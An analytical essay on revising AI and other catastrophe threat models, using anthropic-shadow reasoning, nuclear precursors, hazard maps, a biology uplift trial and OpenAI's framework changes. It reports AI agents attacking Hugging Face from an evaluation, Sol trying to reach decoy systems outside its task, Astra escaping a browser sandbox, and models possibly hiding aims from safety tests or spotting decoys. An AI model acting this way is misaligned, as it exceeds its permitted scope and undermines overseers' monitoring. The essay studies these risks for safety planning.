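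The online post *consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that if the world in 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared, people who fear an AI catastrophe should stop and reconsider. Several commenters thought that a quiet 2028 would show very little. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines expected the decisive period to be around 2032 to 2037.

The arithmetic supports the commenters. If someone is 50% sure that the threat is real, and a real threat would have a 20% chance of striking by the end of 2028, seeing nothing happen by then lowers their belief only to 44%. But the author also reasonably asked for predictions that could fail sooner. Commenters suggested watching whether companies keep building much larger computing systems and whether their revenues keep growing. Those signs would help to predict when very capable AI might arrive, but not whether it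 would be dangerous.

Palladium's list of failed apocalypses is mainly evidence about the people who make and spread such predictions. If societies often exaggerate technological dangers, analysts should treat widespread fear of AI as weaker evidence of danger. But the list is weak evidence against any particular argument about AI, and it is too soon to call some of the predictions on it failures. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, there would still have been a 44% chance of avoiding one for that long.

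### Can survivors learn from having survived?

No one could have written Palladium's list if one of the predicted apocalypses had killed everybody. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that these failed predictions are little comfort because people can only look back on predictions that failed.

The post relies on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which claims that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy all observers occur. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes partly from the Earth's past, but no inhabited planet's past can include an event that ended life there. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had gone further in *Nature* in 2005, arguing that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, our having survived that long doesn't let us rule out,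 with 99% confidence, that something sterilises a typical region of space every 1,000 years. Any observers would be in a region that had escaped by chance, however rare such regions were.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, compares this reasoning to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. A woman who catches only large fish has learned nothing about whether the pond contains small ones. But suppose she knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond. Then the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that limit alone doesn't determine what she can infer. Thomas argues that the existence of any observers after a long time is likewise evidence that the danger is low.

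Imagine two million planets, half with a high risk of supervolcanic eruptions and half with a low one. In each period, the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 on a high-risk planet and 1 in 11 on a low-risk planet. Every eruption has a 90% chance of ending life. After 11 periods, the planets look like this:

| | High-risk planets | Low-risk planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
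| Life survives | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Life survives and the record shows exactly one eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

The survivors on high-risk planets see a misleading record. They find one eruption on average, although the true rate would produce five or six, and Ćirković and colleagues use this 5.5-fold gap as an example of the bias. But hardly any high-risk planets have survivors. Someone who finds exactly one eruption in the record is on a low-risk planet about 99 times in 100, so the observed rate of 1 in 11 is still a good estimate. Thomas shows that the two effects generally cancel out when the record is long enough. Crisford had already concluded in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) that the simple estimate is probably fine, but acknowledged that the argument might be missing something because so many clever people accept the opposite view.

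A defender of the anthropic shadow can object to the mixture of planets. Even if every planet were high-risk, a big enough universe would still have some survivors, who would find themselves alive whatever the risk was. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who lives on a safe planet and studies Earth's history. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so its survival is clearly evidence about the risk for her. A human with the same geological data knows nothing relevant that she doesn't, so it would be odd for the two to reach different estimates. Thomas acknowledges that the analysis depends on a disputed assumption about whether people should match their beliefs to known chances when the outcome affects how many observers exist. His answer still seems more natural than one that makes the risk on Earth depend on who is calculating it.

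Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. They reasoned that if planet-destroying events were very frequent, most civilisations would have appeared much earlier than ours. They inferred from the Earth's late formation, with 95% confidence, that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (Kent, 2005) objects that their premise does not hold for most of the catastrophes they discuss. On Thomas's view, this indirect argument is unnecessary, because counting the time without such an event gives a lower limit of about 4.5 billion years.

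The dispute matters only for events that would leave few or no observers. If Scenario B killed 10 million people, billions of others would remember it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence. Scientists can also use large disasters that leave witnesses to estimate the risk of larger ones that would leave none.

Even if there is no bias, our long survival is weak evidence about the risk from new technology. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 that humanity would be about a million times more likely to survive its first 200,000 years if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 100 million than if it were 1 in 14,000. Their calculation covers only natural dangers such as asteroids. Engineered viruses and advanced AI did not exist for almost all of that time, so our record of surviving them is at most a few decades long.

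## Which procedures govern the revision of a threat model?

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision once an analyst knows what the evidence concerns. Someone still has to reopen the threat model, choose which part to change, and judge whether a surprise came from a mistake in the model or from bad luck. Some organisations do this on a fixed date, and others do it when a measurement crosses a threshold set in advance. Many wait until something has gone wrong, as the British government did.

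### Britain after Covid-19

British officials had rated an influenza pandemic among the country's gravest risks for more than a decade before Covid-19, yet the country was badly prepared. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry partly blamed the risk assessment. Officials had relied too heavily on one scenario, a severe influenza pandemic, and had planned more for coping with its effects than for stopping its spread. They had paid too little attention to long-term risks, to vulnerable people and to how one emergency can worsen another, and had failed to connect the assessment to what the country could do. The Inquiry wanted them to consider a range of scenarios for each risk instead of a single reasonable worst case.

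British officials were right that a pandemic was likely, but their model failed at a later step because they assumed that nobody could halt a new virus. They wrote in the 2011 influenza strategy that trying to do so would waste resources. That may be true of fast-moving influenza, but the assumption left Britain with little capacity for mass testing and contact tracing when a coronavirus arrived.

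In July 2025, the UK government (2025) reported its progress on the Inquiry's ten recommendations. The table shows the status of five changes to the risk assessment at that time.

| Change | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| More frequent updates | In use, and reflected in the public register since January 2025 |
| Outside expert groups | Five of eight meeting, the other three expected by early 2026 |
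| Red teams, who look for weaknesses in a plan | Pilot planned for autumn 2025, wider service for autumn 2026 |
| Review of the methodology | Planned to begin in late 2025 |
| Assessment of capabilities across many scenarios | Design of a pilot under way |

Only the more frequent updates were fully in place. The government declared two of the ten recommendations closed, but not the one on risk assessment. It had also published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which partly addresses the complaint about long-term risks.

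Updates can substantially change a risk's impact rating, as when officials moved water failure to the top row for impact. Under the new system, a large increase in a risk's impact also makes that risk a priority for a national exercise.

The pilot on capabilities addresses the Inquiry's main criticism most directly. Officials are working with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess how well the country could respond to a broad range of scenarios. If hospitals could take 20,000 extra patients a week, for example, planners could compare that number with the demand from mild influenza, severe influenza and a slower coronavirus to find out where capacity runs out. They don't have to decide which pandemic is the worst plausible one, so choosing the wrong scenario does less damage.

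The 2026 register still gives the pandemic one likelihood score and one impact score, so readers can't see such a range. The government's account also mostly lists meetings, tools and plans. A count of how many risks changed position after an expert group or a red team challenged them would be more informative. If none did over several years, the challenges were probably a formality.

### Learning from precursors

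Nuclear engineers study precursors to accidents because they can't wait for a series of meltdowns to test their models. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. It was running at low power, and the operators found the fault in about 20 minutes. Nobody had passed on the lesson by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor was near full power, the operators took more than two hours to find the fault, and about half the core melted.

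The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the same year. Its analysts take a real fault and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. Its backup generators fail 1 time in 50, a separate steam-driven pump fails 1 time in 100, and the operators fail to improvise some other cooling 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, a power loss leads to core damage 1 time in 50,000. If the generators fail but the pump works, the analysts score the event at 1 in 1,000, because core damage would then have required only the pump and the operators to fail. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000.

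In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but analysts put the chance that the event could have led to core damage at about 6 in 1,000. After the discovery, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered more inspections of the lids at similar plants.

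Scores like these also let engineers check the overall estimate. Ten events scored at 1 in 1,000 during 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) add up to 0.01 expected accidents, or one per 50,000 reactor-years. If the safety model predicted one per million, engineers need to review it. The check is rough because it relies on estimates for the safeguards that did not fail. If one fire could disable both the generators and the pump, the scores understate the danger.

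People read the same near miss as proof of safety or of danger. Precursor scores help with this because the analyst has to state which safeguards remained and how reliable they were, and a critic can dispute either.

AI developers have started to do parts of this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation where the attack began, and added decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did. OpenAI also concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, so in the engineers' terms, a safeguard existed but was not in place where the fault occurred.

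The 56% is an estimate for only one step, whether a model will attack systems outside its task. A precursor score would also need the chances that monitors miss the attack, that defenders fail to stop it, and that it does severe damage, and OpenAI gives none of these. A result of zero is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise a decoy, because a real target would not look like one.

### Bad maps and bad luck

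An earthquake hazard map usually shows, for each place, the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being reached or exceeded in 50 years. Even a perfect map will therefore look wrong in some places. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan was far larger than the national map allowed for on that coast. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, urged seismologists to test their maps against what happens later, as weather forecasters do.

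The simplest test of an earthquake hazard map is to count the places that shook harder than it shows. If a map covers 100 places, about ten should do so over 50 years. Suppose 20 do. If the places were independent, a correct map would do that badly only about 1 time in 500, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. But one earthquake shakes many places at once. If the 100 places fall into ten regions, and all ten places in a region are shaken together, the 20 failures could come from two earthquakes. A correct map would have at least two such regions about 26% of the time, so the number of separate earthquakes matters much more than the number of places shaken.

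Another check is to compare a map's performance with that of cruder maps. Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) compared Japan's hazard maps with about 500 years of recorded shaking. They also tested a map that gave the whole country the same hazard, and others that shuffled the hazard values at random. The uniform and shuffled maps did better than the real ones on the share of places where shaking exceeded the mapped level, but the real maps came closer to the strongest shaking observed at each place. Using both measures showed that the detailed maps contained useful information about where shaking would be strong but got the overall frequency wrong, which neither measure would have shown alone.

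In *Bayes and BOGSAT* (2015), Stein, Spencer and Brooks compare the decision to redraw an earthquake hazard map with the decision to stop believing that a coin is fair after a run of heads. That decision depends on how much reason there was to trust the coin beforehand. Suppose a seismologist is 80% confident in a map that gives a region a 10% chance of strong shaking, and has 20% confidence in a rival map that gives a 30% chance. One strong earthquake lowers confidence in the first map to 57%. A second, in another region where the maps give the same two figures, lowers it to 31%. Someone who was 99% confident at the start would still be 92% confident after both.

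Evidence from outside the record used to judge a map can show sooner whether the map was wrong or the outcome was bad luck. Some geologists had already concluded that the Tohoku coast could produce larger earthquakes than the map assumed, because an enormous tsunami had left sand far inland in 869. Their evidence makes a flawed map the more likely explanation. Without such evidence, mapmakers who raise the hazard wherever the last earthquake struck may only be adjusting the map to a chance event. They also can't count the new map's agreement with that earthquake as a success, because they drew it to fit, so they can test it fairly only against later earthquakes.

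Threat models have the same weakness. If an AI developer adds a scenario the week after an incident, the new model will fit that incident because the developer already knew what happened.

### Revising one step at a time

Splitting a catastrophe into steps lets an analyst revise only the estimates that new evidence affects. In Chin's model of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous abilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A better test of the AI model's abilities changes the hazard estimate, but it doesn't measure how fast a disease spreads, so that estimate can stay the same.

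Chin classifies these weapons as a linear risk, where one step leads to the next. Many other dangers are non-linear, because small failures interact and feed back on each other. In a tightly connected supply chain, for example, a minor delay might spread into a collapse even if no single part fails badly. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends methods that examine how the whole system is controlled, since a chain of steps would leave out the interactions.

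The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) apply a stepwise model to humanity's survival, with four layers of protection. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people may ban the research, powerful AI systems may have goals that wouldn't lead them to destroy humanity (alignment), or people may be able to reliably detect and disable those whose goals would (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

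Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the layers are not independent. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose half the ways oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI. If alignment has failed, those ways fail too, so the chance that oversight works drops from 50% to 25% and the chance of destruction rises to about 9.4%. Grossi then divides the methods into three equal groups: those that need aligned AI, those that need a ban on powerful AI, and those that need neither. If alignment and the ban have both failed, only the last group is left, so oversight has about a 17% chance of working and the chance of destruction is 10.4%.

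Grossi accepts that the formula is correct, because it already uses the probability that each layer fails given that the earlier ones failed. He objects to the numbers people put into it. Someone who asks "how likely is oversight to work?" will probably imagine a world where AI is helpful, and then use the answer for a world where it isn't. An estimator who chose 50% while imagining a world where AI isn't helpful doesn't need to change that estimate.

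Dependence between the steps matters more when new evidence arrives. Suppose researchers discover that AI models can hide their aims from safety tests. An analyst might raise the chance that alignment fails from 50% to 80%, which takes the overall figure from 6.25% to 10%. But the same discovery also makes oversight harder, and if the chance that oversight fails rises to 80% too, the overall figure is 16%. The analyst can still revise step by step, but has to check every step against each new piece of evidence.

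Precautions can also interact, so that one taken early raises the danger at a later step. Grossi suggests that after a serious warning, governments might try to ban powerful AI and cut funding for research. If somebody built it anyway, the methods for controlling it would be out of date. Nuclear accidents slowed the development of safer reactors in a similar way.

Grossi also shows how much the estimate depends on protections that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown layer with a 50% chance of failing halves the estimate to about 3.1%, and adding four instead lowers it to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many to add, so the exact total deserves little trust. A change in one known step can still be informative, because the unknown layers multiply the estimates before and after the change by the same factor, provided the new evidence doesn't affect those layers.

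### A trial of laboratory novices

Suppose an analyst has modeled Scenario B as an engineered epidemic that kills 10 million people. The model uses invented probabilities for a typical year without AI. There is a 10% chance that a group of novices tries to make the agent, a 20% chance that it gets the materials unnoticed, a 5% chance that it completes the laboratory work, and a 10% chance that the agent spreads widely. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of the epidemic, or 1,000 expected deaths a year.

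AI models do very well on written biology tests, so the analyst assumes that their help makes novices five times as likely to complete the laboratory work. That raises the probability of this step from 5% to 25% and expected deaths to 5,000 a year.

Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks either with AI models or with only the internet. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core task, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

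If the analyst replaces 5 with 1.4 and leaves the other three steps unchanged, the laboratory step becomes 7% and expected deaths fall to 1,400 a year, with an interval of 740 to 2,620. Expected deaths due to AI drop from 4,000 to 400. The lower end of the interval would mean that AI makes novices less likely to succeed.

If the earlier estimate rested on evidence, the analyst should combine it with the trial's estimate rather than discard it. Suppose the factor of 5 came with a 95% range from 1.25 to 20. Weighting both estimates by their precision (on a logarithmic scale, since they are multipliers) gives about 1.7, with a range from 1 to 3.1. Expected deaths are then about 1,700 a year. The trial's estimate gets most of the weight because its interval is much narrower.

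This revision treats the laboratory work as one task. If it consists of three tasks, and AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole step becomes about 2.7 times as likely. Using the top of the interval for each task gives a factor of 18, so the pooled figure alone can't rule out the analyst's original 5. Counting the people who finished the core task avoids this problem, but only nine did. By a standard approximation, that count is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. A factor of 5 looks too high for these models and these users, and the best estimate is probably between 1 and 3.

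The trial leaves most of the threat model unchanged. It provides no evidence about whether AI makes more people try, which is where the experts who assessed Murray and colleagues' cyberattack scenario disagreed most. It provides little about trained biologists, who might ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. The participants also used models from mid-2025. If the analyst believes that later models help more, they should raise the estimate for the laboratory step again. But another high score on a written test would be weaker evidence for that than it was before the trial, because high scores did not lead to many more finished experiments.

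An analyst can decide now how the results of a repeat trial would change the estimate. For instance, if newer models make novices at least three times as likely to finish the core task, and the interval excludes 1, the estimate for the laboratory step rises to 15%. If the ratio is close to 1 again with twice as many participants, the estimate falls to 5%. Writing these rules down beforehand makes it much harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

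### OpenAI's rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the change as a rewrite of rules that mostly date from 2023, and reports that models are now approaching or reaching Critical levels that were only hypothetical when the framework was written. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity as reasons for urgency.

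OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The order of events supports that only in part, and shows that the incident and the Critical threshold each caused some of the changes. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company decided it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It then began to monitor all of Astra's work with tools.

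The incident also exposed a mistake in the threat model. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models its own staff used and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and the attack came from an evaluation. It now monitors all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

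OpenAI's Critical threshold is a good example of an indicator chosen in advance. The rule attached to it requires adequate safeguards during development. Fortune describes this as a commitment to pause, but the wording is a little weaker, because a company that thought it already had adequate safeguards could continue.

OpenAI had to use judgement in applying its Critical threshold. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. Experts also watched it break out of a protected browser.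 OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating in 25 days.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by the end of November 2026. None of the nine posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November announces one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, a structure similar to the one the company promised in August. OpenAI has apparently changed its practice before updating the framework, and outsiders still have to judge new models by the 2025 version.

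A company has good reason to revise its framework when the highest level stops being hypothetical. But if it rewrites the thresholds just as its models reach them, it could also make them easier to meet. OpenAI could address this concern by rating Astra under both the old and new rules and explaining any difference.

### Dates, indicators and incidents

A fixed schedule makes people review a threat model when nothing has happened, which is the only time they are likely to lower an estimate. If they revise only after incidents, estimates drift upwards. Suppose 100 companies each know they face a 2% yearly chance of an accident, but every company that has one raises its estimate to 10%. After ten years, about 18 have had an accident, and the other 82 have not reviewed their estimates in light of a decade without one. The average estimate is then about 3.5%, although the danger never changed.

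Scheduled reviews are slow, however. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to review the frameworks they publish under it at least once a year. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews. OpenAI treats its Preparedness Framework as separate from the document it wrote for such laws, and can revise the Preparedness Framework at any time. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had already promised in 2025 that OpenAI would reassess its safeguards if new evidence emerged. This is more flexible than a fixed schedule, but the promise includes no date or measurement, so the company decides what counts as new evidence.

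Indicators can trigger a response within days, as Astra's case shows, and they leave less room for excuses, but they work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen. No threshold for cyber skill would have revealed that evaluations needed more monitoring. Indicators can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. It favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. All developers could calculate perplexity, which makes it attractive as a common standard. But it measures general ability, and the laboratory trial found that the link between general ability and harm was weaker than test scores suggested.

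Incidents are the best way to discover a missing step, since they don't depend on anyone's imagination. But they are harmful, and the most recent one tends to distract planners from other risks. After 2001, American planners made 12 of their 15 scenarios terrorist attacks, and British officials could now prepare too narrowly for another coronavirus. Scoring incidents as precursors, by how few working safeguards were left, reduces this danger because a dull event with one safeguard left scores higher than a frightening one with five.

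Different harms call for different methods of revision. Gradual damage to institutions may never produce an incident, so its threat model needs review dates and indicators, such as recovery times after cyberattacks. Waiting for an engineered epidemic to happen would be intolerable, so analysts must rely mainly on precursors and trials. Fraud and ordinary ransomware happen so often that analysts can update their estimates every month from the losses.

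Whoever owns a threat model usually also decides whether the evidence against it counts. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, and OpenAI rates its own models. Outsiders can check such judgements if, for each revision, the owner records the old estimate, the evidence, the step it affected and the new estimate. The record for the laboratory novices would be one line, with the factor of 5 crossed out and the reason given.
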